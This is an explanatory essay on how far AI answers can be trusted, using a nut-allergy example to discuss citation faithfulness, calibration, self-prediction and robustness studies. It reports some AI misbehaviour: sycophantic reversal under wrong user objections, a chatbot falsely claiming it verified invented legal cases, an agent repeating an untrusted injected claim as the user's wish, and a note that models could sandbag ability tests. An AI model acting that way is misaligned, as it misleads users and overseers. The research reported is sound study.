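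Checking that a cited source exists is even less informative. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on medical records, over 99 per cent of citations to policy documents pointed to a real document and passage. A model judge found that the passage supported the claim for only 63 per cent of citations in one set of results and 81 per cent in another. Longer research doesn't necessarily help. Leung and colleagues report an earlier finding that the accuracy of support fell by about 42 per cent as systems went from 2 to 150 searches and other tool calls.

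Some answers have no citations to check. *Who Gets Named* (2026) sent 2,400 questions to four commercial models on 24 July 2026 and asked for a live web search each time. About 7 per cent of all answers, and 23 per cent of those from OpenAI's model, cited nothing.

### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these figures come from automatic judges and are only as reliable as those judges. Google DeepMind (2024) used judges from three companies in the first version of the Grounding test, in case a judge favoured answers from its own model family.

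Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges. They took a long report on 25 topics and edited about 60 per cent of its claims to introduce errors and bad citations, which gave them 624 claim-citation pairs. The citation supported the claim in about 115 pairs (18.4 per cent). The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, but the statistical uncertainty was so large that no judge was clearly better than the others.

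An F1 score combines the share of good citations that a judge accepts with the share of its accepted citations that are good. It is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of good citations accepted, FP the number of bad ones accepted and FN the number of good ones rejected. Very different judges can have the same score. Suppose one judge accepts all 115 good citations along with 77 bad ones, while another accepts 69 of the good ones and no bad ones. Both score about 0.75. Ben would much prefer the second, because he loses far more by relying on a bad citation than by ignoring a good one.

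To measure these errors, people have to check a sample of the same citations. Suppose they find that a judge accepts 90 per cent of good citations and 20 per cent of bad ones. If s is the real share of good citations, the judge will report

r = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s), so s = (r − 0.2)/0.7.

A system with 20 per cent good citations gets a reported score of 34 per cent, and a system with 95 per cent gets 86.5. The judge's errors make systems look more alike than they are by raising the scores of bad ones and lowering those of good ones. The formula corrects the reported share but doesn't identify which citations the judge got wrong. For the worse system, 16 of every 34 accepted citations would still be bad.

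The correction assumes that the people are right. In Leung and colleagues' study, six models labelled every pair before a human reviewer settled the labels, so the reviewer might have missed mistakes that all six models made. Where the models disagreed about support, each matched the reviewer's final label only 43 to 67 per cent of the time. People also find some of these tasks hard. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that humans match a scientific claim to the right paper 69.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the paper's own system does (68.1 per cent). It is therefore better to have several people judge each citation without seeing the automatic verdict, and to report how often they agree with one another.

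### Whether the system used what it cites

Even if the recipe card says what the chatbot claims, the chatbot may have written the claim from memory and attached the card afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped to cause it. For example, a model that already remembers Berlin as the capital of Germany can cite a page that agrees, and the result looks the same as if it had used the page.

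Ben was in a similar position when he noticed the allergen sheet only after eating half his dish. The test was whether he would have stopped eating if the sheet had listed almonds. Researchers can run the same test on a language model by changing the document and checking whether its answer changes.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether six open models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took their claims from retrieved passages or from memory. They chose an answer that contained a value such as a date, replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. This happened for 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of claims, depending on the model. Within one family of models, the larger ones generally did it more often. In the four largest models, at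 least 89 per cent of the claims counted as coming from memory still carried a citation, although the passages no longer contained the original value.

At first the researchers forgot to change the titles of the passages, so a model could still read the true date there, and the measured rates were about twice as high. One model kept to its memory more often when the false date was further out, for 4.6 per cent of claims at 2 to 5 years and 16.3 per cent at 120 to 200 years. It may be reasonable to distrust a page that puts an event in the wrong century, but it is misleading to cite that page for the right date. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model did better by reporting the date in the passage, giving the date it had from memory, and saying that the source seemed to be wrong.

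The test shows whether a model answers from memory or from the passage when the two conflict. When they agree, as they normally do, either could have produced the answer. One model could give the right value without a passage for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of those. That doesn't show that it relied on the original passages.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into another document that didn't support the claim, and checked whether the model would cite that document. It did 12 per cent of the time when the document was random, 57 per cent when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

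Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9.1 to 14.8 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

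The control also showed that one of the original comparisons is hard to interpret. If the model was already citing a document for something else, it would count as citing that document with or without the planted phrase, unless one checks which claim the citation belongs to. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. They found no improvement in how faithful the citations were, but the study could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points.

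A planted phrase shows that a model chooses citations superficially, but not that its answer came from memory. The model could have learned about Heath Ledger from the first article and then attached the wrong citation number. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) supports the narrower conclusion. It traced the internal computations of one model and found that citation decisions depended heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

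In a test by Abbas and colleagues, entailment programs did no better than chance at picking out the claims a model had made from memory. The researchers argue that checking for support can't detect post-rationalisation, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is right when the passages are unaltered, but it doesn't explain their result. They had removed the original dates, so the cited passages didn't agree with the claims from memory, and a competent judge should have noticed. The programs seem to have overlooked wrong dates, which is a more basic fault and worrying for anyone who uses them to check numbers.

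If Ben opens the recipe card and it lists no nuts, he has the same grounds for his belief whether the chatbot used the card to answer or found it afterwards. Faithfulness matters more when he doesn't read the sources, because he is then relying on the chatbot to have based its answer on them. It also matters when there are many documents, because a system that searches for one that supports its answer will often find it, even if the answer is false and most of the other documents contradict it. Ben should therefore check what the other documents show, as well as whether the cited one supports the answer.

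### How confidence responds to evidence

A system that uses evidence properly should also adjust its confidence in response. On the Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E) > P(H), disconfirms it if P(H | E) < P(H), and is irrelevant if the two are equal. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o follow this pattern by giving them questions with different kinds of evidence and asking how confident they were in their answers. The table gives GPT-4o's average confidence and accuracy, in per cent.

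| Evidence | Science: confidence | Science: correct | Arithmetic: confidence | Arithmetic: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 73.0 | 92.4 | 24.0 |
| True | 98.6 | 91.5 | 99.1 | 97.0 |
| Conflicting with the truth | 87.5 | 67.5 | 88.3 | 16.5 |
| Irrelevant | 86.1 | 70.0 | 89.0 | 19.5 |

True evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, as it should. Irrelevant evidence should have changed nothing, but it lowered GPT-4o's confidence about as much as conflicting evidence did. When the researchers mixed true sentences with contradictory ones, GPT-4o's confidence on the science questions was 97.7 per cent, almost as high as with true evidence alone. If the chatbot behaved like this, Ben couldn't tell from its confidence that the recipe card and the label disagreed.

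The researchers also supplied explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or from a vague memory. With these, GPT-4o's accuracy in science rose to 88 per cent, but its confidence hardly changed. Many of those answers were presumably right only because the supplied guess happened to be right, much as in a Gettier case.

These results don't fit the Bayesian definitions perfectly, because H should be the same hypothesis before and after the evidence. The researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave each time, even if that answer had changed. A model that treated a misleading page as reliable could reasonably switch to the wrong answer and be confident in it, so the results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret than those for irrelevant evidence. Both models are also old, and newer ones may respond differently.

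Language models may not treat evidence as necessary for making a claim. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models what a speaker could say in various situations. The models' answers allowed the speaker to assert what she believed even when her evidence showed the opposite.

### A supported claim may still be false

Systems that keep a memory between conversations can also retrieve a claim long after losing track of where it came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reads an untrusted document stating that the user likes to share data publicly. The agent summarises this into its profile of the user, and in a later session it tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

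He and Yu separate four properties of a claim p that such a system could easily confuse. The sign ⇏ means "does not imply".

- Stored(p) ⇏ True(p). Storing a claim only records that the system received it.
- Authenticated(p) ⇏ True(p). A digital signature shows who sent a message, but the sender may be mistaken or lying.
- Supported(p) ⇏ True(p). The evidence can meet every rule the system has and still be wrong, like the supplier's label.
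- Not supported(p) ⇏ not true(p). A system may have no evidence for something true.

They also count two sources as independent only if both trace back to acceptable original documents or observations and have none of these in common. The chatbot's first claim cites the recipe card and an allergen sheet copied from it, so by this definition it has only one independent source.

He and Yu wrote a program that checks claims against such rules before an agent may state them. In 24 cases they wrote by hand, it blocked all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones. A simpler rule that only labelled each claim with its source allowed 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. The test used no language model, so it shows only that the program follows its rules when someone has already set out the claims and their origins. The program doesn't extract these from ordinary conversation, which is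 harder.

The fourth property matters when an answer fails the check. If Ben finds that the chatbot has no support for "the chef followed the card today", he loses a reason to think the chef didn't add almonds, but he gains no reason to think the chef did. He should go back to the probability he had before the chatbot answered and decide whether to ask the chef.

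## AI systems: checking whether stated confidence can be acted on

Suppose the restaurant's chatbot says it is 95 per cent sure that the dish has no nuts. Ben needs 0.9999, so he still has to ask the chef. Tess has a mild allergy and a threshold of 0.8, so she could eat at once if she could trust the figure. Whether she can trust it depends on where it comes from and how often such answers are true.

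### Where the number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. One can average these probabilities over an answer (usually as logarithms) and treat the result as a measure of confidence. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, compare this with other methods. The main ones are:

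| Method | What one does | What the number measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average them over the answer | How expected that wording is | The probabilities, which many companies hide |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how confident it is | What the model writes when asked | Ordinary use |
| Agreement | Ask the question several times and compare the answers | How stable the answer is | Ordinary use, at several times the cost |
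| Trained probe | Train a separate program on answers already marked right or wrong | How well the model's internal numbers separate right answers from wrong ones | The model's internals and the marked answers |

Token probabilities depend on wording, so "It contains no nuts" and "this one is nut-free" get different probabilities even though they make the same claim. A variant of the method partly avoids this by showing the model a claim, asking whether it is true, and using the probability that the next token is "yes". Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, for example if the chatbot looks up the same outdated recipe card each time. A probe may respond to something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein, for example, tested probes that failed on negated sentences.

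Mahaut and colleagues tried these methods on eight open models and found that probes were the most reliable. Stated percentages and agreement, the two methods Tess can use as a customer, were workable alternatives for models trained to follow instructions. But the comparison measured how well each method ranked true claims above false ones, and a method can do that well while giving numbers that are consistently too high.

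Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Kadavath and colleagues published in 2022. They distinguished the probability a model gives to a claim it is shown from the probability that it will answer a question correctly, and they trained a probe to estimate the second. Their work and a study by Lin and colleagues from the same year suggested that models could express calibrated confidence if asked in the right way.

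Developers have since trained most chatbots further by rewarding answers that people prefer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this training distorts a model's internal probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which models trained this way could state percentages that were more reliable than their token probabilities. The 2022 results are therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots, and a stated percentage isn't necessarily less reliable than an internal probability.

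### Calibration and accuracy side by side

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Every prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means guessing among the four options. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25 per cent would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, including Claude Opus 4.1, although it got 67 per cent of the questions right.

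Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 much harder questions, mostly from academic experts. When the test came out in early 2025, models typically got fewer than 10 per cent right and had calibration errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026 the most accurate model got 54.8 per cent right, with a calibration error of 39 points. Two other models got 46.5 and 46.4 per cent right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points.

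*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models in the role of financial analysts finding answers in a folder of documents. Each model answered 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with many irrelevant ones added.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and calibration error in percentage points. The results for *Humanity's Last Exam* are from February 2026 and come from an encyclopedia article of the same name. The errors for the document test are calculated from the four confidence bands that Sánchez reports.

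| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPT-5 Standard | 76.6 | 6.7 |
| Multiple choice | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 6.9 |
| Multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 8.6 |
| Multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| Multiple choice | One human volunteer | 70.5 | 5.3 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 (root mean square) |
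| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 (root mean square) |
| Relevant documents only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9 | 15.6 |
| All documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9 | 18.8 |
| Relevant documents only | Claude Fable 5 | 89.4 | 4.5 |
| All documents | Claude Fable 5 | 77.9 | 10.1 |

A model can have a low calibration error and still be bad at the task. The human volunteer had the lowest error on the multiple-choice test but got fewer questions right than several models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was among the three best-calibrated models, with an error of 13 points, but its accuracy was only 41 per cent. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model could even get an error of zero the way forecaster B did, by always stating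 its overall accuracy as its confidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 were quite well calibrated on one test and badly calibrated on another. Part of the difference comes from the measures, because a root mean square gives more weight to large gaps than an average does. But the measures can't explain all of it. No gap is larger than 1, so the average gap is at least the square of the root mean square. A root mean square error of 0.5 therefore implies an average gap of at least 0.25, about three times Gemini's on the multiple-choice questions.

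Scale and its partners accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which probably explains some of the rest. Even a model that is calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions chosen because similar models got them wrong, much as forecaster A looks overconfident on the daily specials. Errors in the answer key make this worse. According to the encyclopedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

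Sánchez's results show that a model's stated confidence may barely change when a search gets harder. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers when it had only the relevant documents, and for 118 of 123 when it had all the documents. These answers had an average confidence of about 98 in both conditions, and a little over 80 per cent of them were marked correct. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the grading, because Sánchez's program sometimes marked a correct answer wrong for its wording. Allowing for a few common variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts. Across the six models he tested with all the documents, 72 per cent of the answers marked wrong had a confidence of 80 or more, which fell to about 50 per cent after a provisional correction of the grading.

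### Whether models can predict their own success

All these percentages concern an answer the model has already given. Someone who wants to hand a whole task to an AI system needs to know beforehand whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict this.

In the first, they showed models 1,140 programming tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. The instructions said not to solve the task yet, and warned that failing it later would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the models attempt the tasks. They switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before replying, because a model could have used it to solve the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

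Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still tended to give higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Newer and more capable models weren't generally better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models improved from one to the next.

The second experiment made the models act on their estimates. Each model received nine offers in a row, each for one programming task. For each offer, it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result, earning $1 if the code worked and losing $1 if it failed, so its action threshold was 0.5. When the next offer came, the model could still see its earlier estimates, decisions, code and results.

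The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as one that declined every offer. A model that perfectly predicted its successes would average 50 cents an offer, or $4.50 over the nine offers. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

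GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates as the failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline more offers, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half, which raised its profits. Its ability to tell which tasks it could solve had not improved, but a model that accepts every offer makes no use of that ability, so Sonnet could earn more just by declining the offers it rated lowest. Even after failing half of the tasks, every model in the experiment predicted more successes than it achieved.

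Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the losses came from bad estimates or bad decisions. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the stated probability that best separated the offers a model accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions and implied that the models were somewhat averse to risk. The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their estimates, and that the losses came from the estimates. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they fitted the cut-offs to the same decisions they were explaining. The models also wrote the percentage and the decision in the same short reply, so the decision may simply have followed from the percentage.

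Suppose an overconfident model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it states 0.8 confidence on every offer but succeeds half the time, that confidence implies an average gain of 60 cents per offer, but the model only breaks even. If each failure cost $3 instead, the confidence needed to accept an offer would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The model would still accept every offer, with an implied gain of 20 cents each, but would lose an average of $1 per offer.

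In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software problems, taking up to 70 steps on each, and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others. A high estimate late in a long task therefore isn't necessarily more trustworthy than one at the start.

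The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their successors may do better, especially with hidden reasoning switched on. On the other hand, the tasks in the second experiment were ones that every model in the original group had solved or every one had failed. Those should be easier to tell apart than borderline tasks, so the experiment may have made the models' judgment look better than it would be in ordinary work. (Poor judgment of this kind also has an advantage. Barkan and colleagues note that an AI system can't deliberately aim for a low score on a test of its abilities unless it can tell which questions it would get right.)

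### Checking a system on one's own questions

None of these tests asks about sauces, and calibration can change a great deal from one set of questions to another. Tess, or more realistically the restaurant, has to collect its own record:

1. Gather questions like the ones that customers will ask. Put them to the chatbot with the same instructions and documents it will have in use, and record each answer with its stated confidence.
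2. Find out the truth without relying on the chatbot, for example by having the kitchen test the dishes.
3. Group the answers by stated confidence, with one group close to the action threshold, and work out the share of true answers in each.
4. Calculate how far chance could have moved that share, and compare the resulting range with the threshold.
5. Repeat the check whenever the model, its instructions, its documents or the questions change.

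The third step is to check calibration near the threshold, because errors elsewhere may not affect any decision. If answers given with 99 per cent confidence are true only 95 per cent of the time, Tess should still act on them. Errors close to her threshold of 0.8 are more likely to matter. Fable 5 was well calibrated overall when it had only the relevant documents, but of the 20 answers it gave with 80 to 89 per cent confidence, only 13 were right. Its average confidence in those answers was 86 per cent. If the chatbot's answers about dishes had the same record, Tess would expect to gain 0.31 units per dish but would lose 0.75 on average.

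Suppose the restaurant finds 100 answers with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, and 95 of them are true. This looks like perfect calibration, but a sample of 100 leaves a good deal of room for chance. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Barkan and colleagues also use, gives a 95 per cent interval in two steps:

- The lower end is the long-run share of true answers at which 95 *or more* out of 100 would be true only 2.5 per cent of the time. That share is 88.7 per cent.
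- The upper end is the share at which 95 *or fewer* would be true only 2.5 per cent of the time. That share is 98.4 per cent.

The whole interval is above Tess's threshold of 80 per cent and below Ben's of 99.99 per cent, so she can act on these answers but he can't. The result is inconclusive for someone with a threshold of 90 per cent, who needs a larger sample. If 950 out of 1,000 answers were true, the interval would run from about 93.5 to 96.3 per cent, and that person could act too.

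The same method gives an interval of 41 to 85 per cent for Fable 5's 13 out of 20. That includes Tess's threshold, so the sample is a reason to be cautious and collect more answers, but it doesn't prove that she would lose by acting. Even this interval is too narrow, because the method assumes that the answers are independent. Sánchez asked each question three times, and a model that misreads a document once may well misread it again. If the restaurant collects a hundred answers, they should come from a hundred different questions.

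Once the sample is large enough, Tess can replace the stated figure with the measured one, as she could with forecaster C. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* lists histogram binning, a correction of this kind, among the standard ones. The restaurant should then test the corrected figures on new answers, because figures fitted to a sample will match that sample better than later ones.

A newer model may need a new correction, and it may not be better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, and its Brier score of 0.367 was the worst of all. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.227. A small repeat check can also miss a real decline. If the restaurant replaces its model and 90 out of 100 answers given at 95 per cent confidence are now true, the new model makes twice as many errors as before, but the interval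 runs from 82 to 95 per cent and the difference could easily be due to chance. Tess could still act on those answers, but someone with a threshold of 90 per cent should stop until the restaurant has checked more.

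## AI systems: checking whether an answer survives small changes

Suppose the chatbot tells Tess that the dish has no nuts. She asks again in slightly different words, and it replies that the sauce contains almonds. At least one answer is wrong, and which one she got first depended on how she happened to phrase the question.

Pritchard thinks that all of today's generative AI is fragile in this way. His argument in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* has five steps:

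1. It is appropriate to rely on a source of information only if the source could not easily be in error.
2. Generative AI is usually right, but it could easily give a false answer.
3. So it isn't appropriate to rely on generative AI, which makes it untrustworthy (from 1 and 2).
4. A person knows something only if her basis for believing it could not easily have led her to a false belief.
5. So a person whose only basis for a belief is that it came from generative AI doesn't have knowledge (from 2 and 4).

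He allows that people can gain knowledge *with* AI if they look out for errors and have independent support for its output. He limits the argument to current generative AI and leaves open whether later systems could be trustworthy.

### Testing the premises

The paper came out in August 2026, so critics have had little time to publish replies, but older arguments bear on each of its premises.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what it means to rely on a source. If it only means acting on the answer, the premise is too strong, as Nora's bet on her lottery ticket showed. It can likewise be reasonable for Ann to eat based on a chatbot's answer if the chatbot is rarely wrong, even if it could easily be wrong. The premise is more plausible if relying on an answer means treating it as settled and no longer allowing for a mistake.

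The fourth premise is a version of the disputed claim that knowledge requires safety. *On the Possibility of Knowledge through Unsafe Testimony* (Madison, 2020) discusses Sanford Goldberg's view that a hearer can gain knowledge even from unsafe testimony. Jennifer Lackey and Charlie Pelling criticise Goldberg's examples, though Pelling adds one of his own. For example, a careless waiter might have a manager who listens to every answer and corrects each mistake at once. The waiter could easily say something false, but Ben couldn't easily end up believing it. Pritchard can accept this case, because the basis for Ben's belief includes the manager as well as the waiter.

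The second premise matters most, and Pritchard's main evidence for it is that AI systems invent things, including sources. When a user points out such an error, the system usually admits it at once. He infers that it was neither confused nor trying to deceive. On his view, the system gives true answers by default because it has learned to imitate experts, but it is indifferent to the truth, so it can easily produce falsehoods too.

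A source can be safe even if it is indifferent to the truth. A thermometer, to which Pritchard himself compares AI, is indifferent in this way, but a good one could not easily be wrong.

He also points out that a system may describe one image correctly and get another badly wrong, although people can't see any difference between them. The research he cites is from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how today's chatbots behave. Researchers tend to find such images by searching for a change that fools the system, and a change that takes a search to find may hardly ever happen by itself. For Pritchard, that rarity wouldn't make the error remote, because so little has to change, but it does matter for estimating how often the system will be wrong.

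Errors on other questions are even weaker evidence. A chatbot that invents court cases may still name the right capital of France however the question is worded. If the method is "asking a chatbot", the invented cases could make its answer about France unsafe too, but "asking a person" would be unsafe by the same standard. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology* explains that the description of the method is supposed to exclude irrelevant ways of going wrong. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) similarly thinks it makes no sense to give a single percentage of true answers for chatbots, because it would vary with the chatbot, its version, the topic and the wording of the question.

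Giving a chatbot access to the kitchen's files, or having a second program check its answers, changes the method again. Pritchard's exception requires the support to be independent. Magnus recounts how a court fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. It is less clear what Pritchard should say about a system that does compare each answer with the recipe card before Ben sees it. Ben would then be trusting only a machine, but perhaps one that could not easily go wrong. Someone would have to test the system on questions like his to find out.

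### Four small changes

Anyone can create a few similar situations and see how a chatbot answers, although it's impossible to observe what it would have answered in all of them.

| Small change | What stays the same | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in other words | The meaning of the question | The answer depended on the wording |
| Ask again in the same words | The whole question | The answer depended partly on chance |
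| Add an irrelevant detail | The facts that matter | Something irrelevant affected the answer |
| Object without giving a reason | Nearly all the evidence | The answer depended on what the user seemed to want |

Asking a chatbot the same question again can produce a new answer because it normally chooses each token partly at random. An earlier method, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. One collects several answers and groups those that mean the same, usually by checking whether each entails the other. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 when ten answers all mean "no nuts", about 0.50 when eight mean "no nuts" and two mean "almonds", and about 0.69 when the answers split evenly between the two. Differences in wording affect token probabilities, but grouping by meaning keeps them from affecting semantic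 entropy.

Irrelevant details can greatly affect an AI system's performance. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which is itself about wording, cites one study in which irrelevant clauses in mathematical problems caused large changes in performance, and another in which changing only the format of a prompt moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

### The same question in other words

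Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on samples from four sets of questions, including 1,129 from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA. A language model rewrote each question in several ways, for example by reordering clauses or making it more formal. The researchers dropped rewordings that were too similar to the original, and those that failed either of two automatic checks for a change of meaning. They also switched off the random choice of tokens, so that only the wording could change the answer. They then compared three kinds of accuracy:

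- accuracy in *every* wording, the share of questions that a model gets right however they are worded;
- *original* accuracy, the share it gets right as first written;
- accuracy in *any* wording, the share it gets right in at least one version.

The table gives some of the results. The gap is the percentage of questions answered correctly in at least one wording minus the percentage answered correctly in every wording.

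| Questions | Model | Every | Original | Any | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 12.7 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 24.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 3 0.6B | 8.5 | 20.4 | 43.1 | 34.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 3 4B | 16.9 | 35.7 | 63.0 | 46.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 3 32B | 44.1 | 65.2 | 75.5 | 31.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 3 32B, with long reasoning | 69.8 | 81.8 | 87.6 | 17.8 |
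| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 76.3 | 85.7 | 27.2 |

On TruthfulQA, the gap is widest for models of middling ability and narrower for the strongest. The results with long reasoning cover only 275 questions, compared with 388 without it. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 has a wider gap than GPT-3.5, but only because GPT-3.5 gets few questions right in any wording. GPT-4.1's accuracy in every wording is about 65 per cent of its original accuracy, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-3.5.

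Average accuracy does not show most of these changes in answers. The 1.7B version of Qwen 3 got 16.9 per cent of 385 TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording, and the same share right when scored on its majority answer across the wordings. But the published rates imply that it lost 22 of its 65 correct answers and gained 22 others. On about 45 more questions, it switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

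Some of the apparent instability may come from rewordings that change a question's meaning. "Is there any nut in the dish?" and "Is the dish suitable for someone with a nut allergy?" look similar, but a dish with no nuts in it can still be unsuitable if it was cooked in an almond-coated pan. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 97 per cent of a sample of SimpleQA pairs. If 3 per cent of rewordings change the meaning and each question has eight of them, about 22 per cent of questions will have at least one bad rewording. The researchers repeated one mathematical test with stricter checks and still found large gaps, so bad rewordings are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

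The number of wordings also affects the results. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each wording right will get all eight right only 43 per cent of the time. Adding wordings can only lower the share of questions a model gets right in every wording and raise the share it gets right in at least one, so the gaps between these shares in two studies aren't comparable unless the studies used similar numbers of wordings.

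Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model knows the answer but can't always retrieve it, since it is very unlikely to guess the capital of France by chance. This is less convincing when there are only a few plausible answers. A model with a one-in-four chance of guessing right will do so at least once in eight independent attempts about 90 per cent of the time.

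They also tried having the model reword the question before answering. They count this as an improvement because six of seven models gave more correct answers on SimpleQA. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its wrong ones rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent. If a wrong answer loses half a point, as it does for Ann, GPT-3.5's score per 100 questions fell from about −11 to −22, while GPT-4.1's rose from about 14 to 17.

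*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared answers to a question with answers to an equivalent series of smaller questions, and found inconsistency in even the most advanced models it tested. On one benchmark, consistency reached only 59.7 per cent. Newer models may still be steadier than those described above, none of which dates from 2026.

### When the user objects

A model may change its answer because a user objects, even if the objection is wrong. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) put 2,000 true statements to seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each statement came in three versions, in which the user claimed to know that it was correct, claimed to know that it was incorrect, or admitted not knowing. Compared with the third, neutral version, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by over 35 per cent when the user was right and fell by nearly 30 per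 cent when the user was wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate in both cases. All seven models were worst calibrated when the user was wrong, which is when someone like Tess most needs to know how far to trust the answer.

Most of the models were more consistent about statements they had misjudged in the neutral version. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to people who are most certain when they know least. The comparison is speculative, but the result is a reason not to treat firmness as a sign of truth. The test is also limited because every statement in it is true, so a model that agreed with every statement, whatever the user thought of it, would get a perfect score.

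In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether philosophical arguments would lead models to revise reasonable positions. They first asked a model whether it agreed with such a position. They then cited a tradition such as ancient scepticism to argue that nobody could hold the position with certainty, and asked whether the model would revise it. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often, on 23.3 per cent of the 90 items, and Mistral's Ministral 8B most often, on 86.7 per cent.

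These figures exaggerate how often the models abandoned a true claim. Only 20 of the 90 items were factual, and a model that only added qualifications could count as partly giving way. The models fully reversed their positions on between 1.1 and 12.2 per cent of the items. The automatic judge and human annotators agreed on whether a model had given way at all in only 77.6 per cent of a sample. In some cases, a person might reasonably have become less certain too.

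A model that withstands one objection may still give way to the next. Nemotron resisted the first argument best, but when a test on four models added a second, its answers got worse in 31.6 per cent of comparisons, the highest rate of the four. In a separate test on two small models, sampling several replies and choosing the one with the least hedging made little difference. Telling the models beforehand that a philosophical argument isn't by itself a reason to revise a factual claim worked better.

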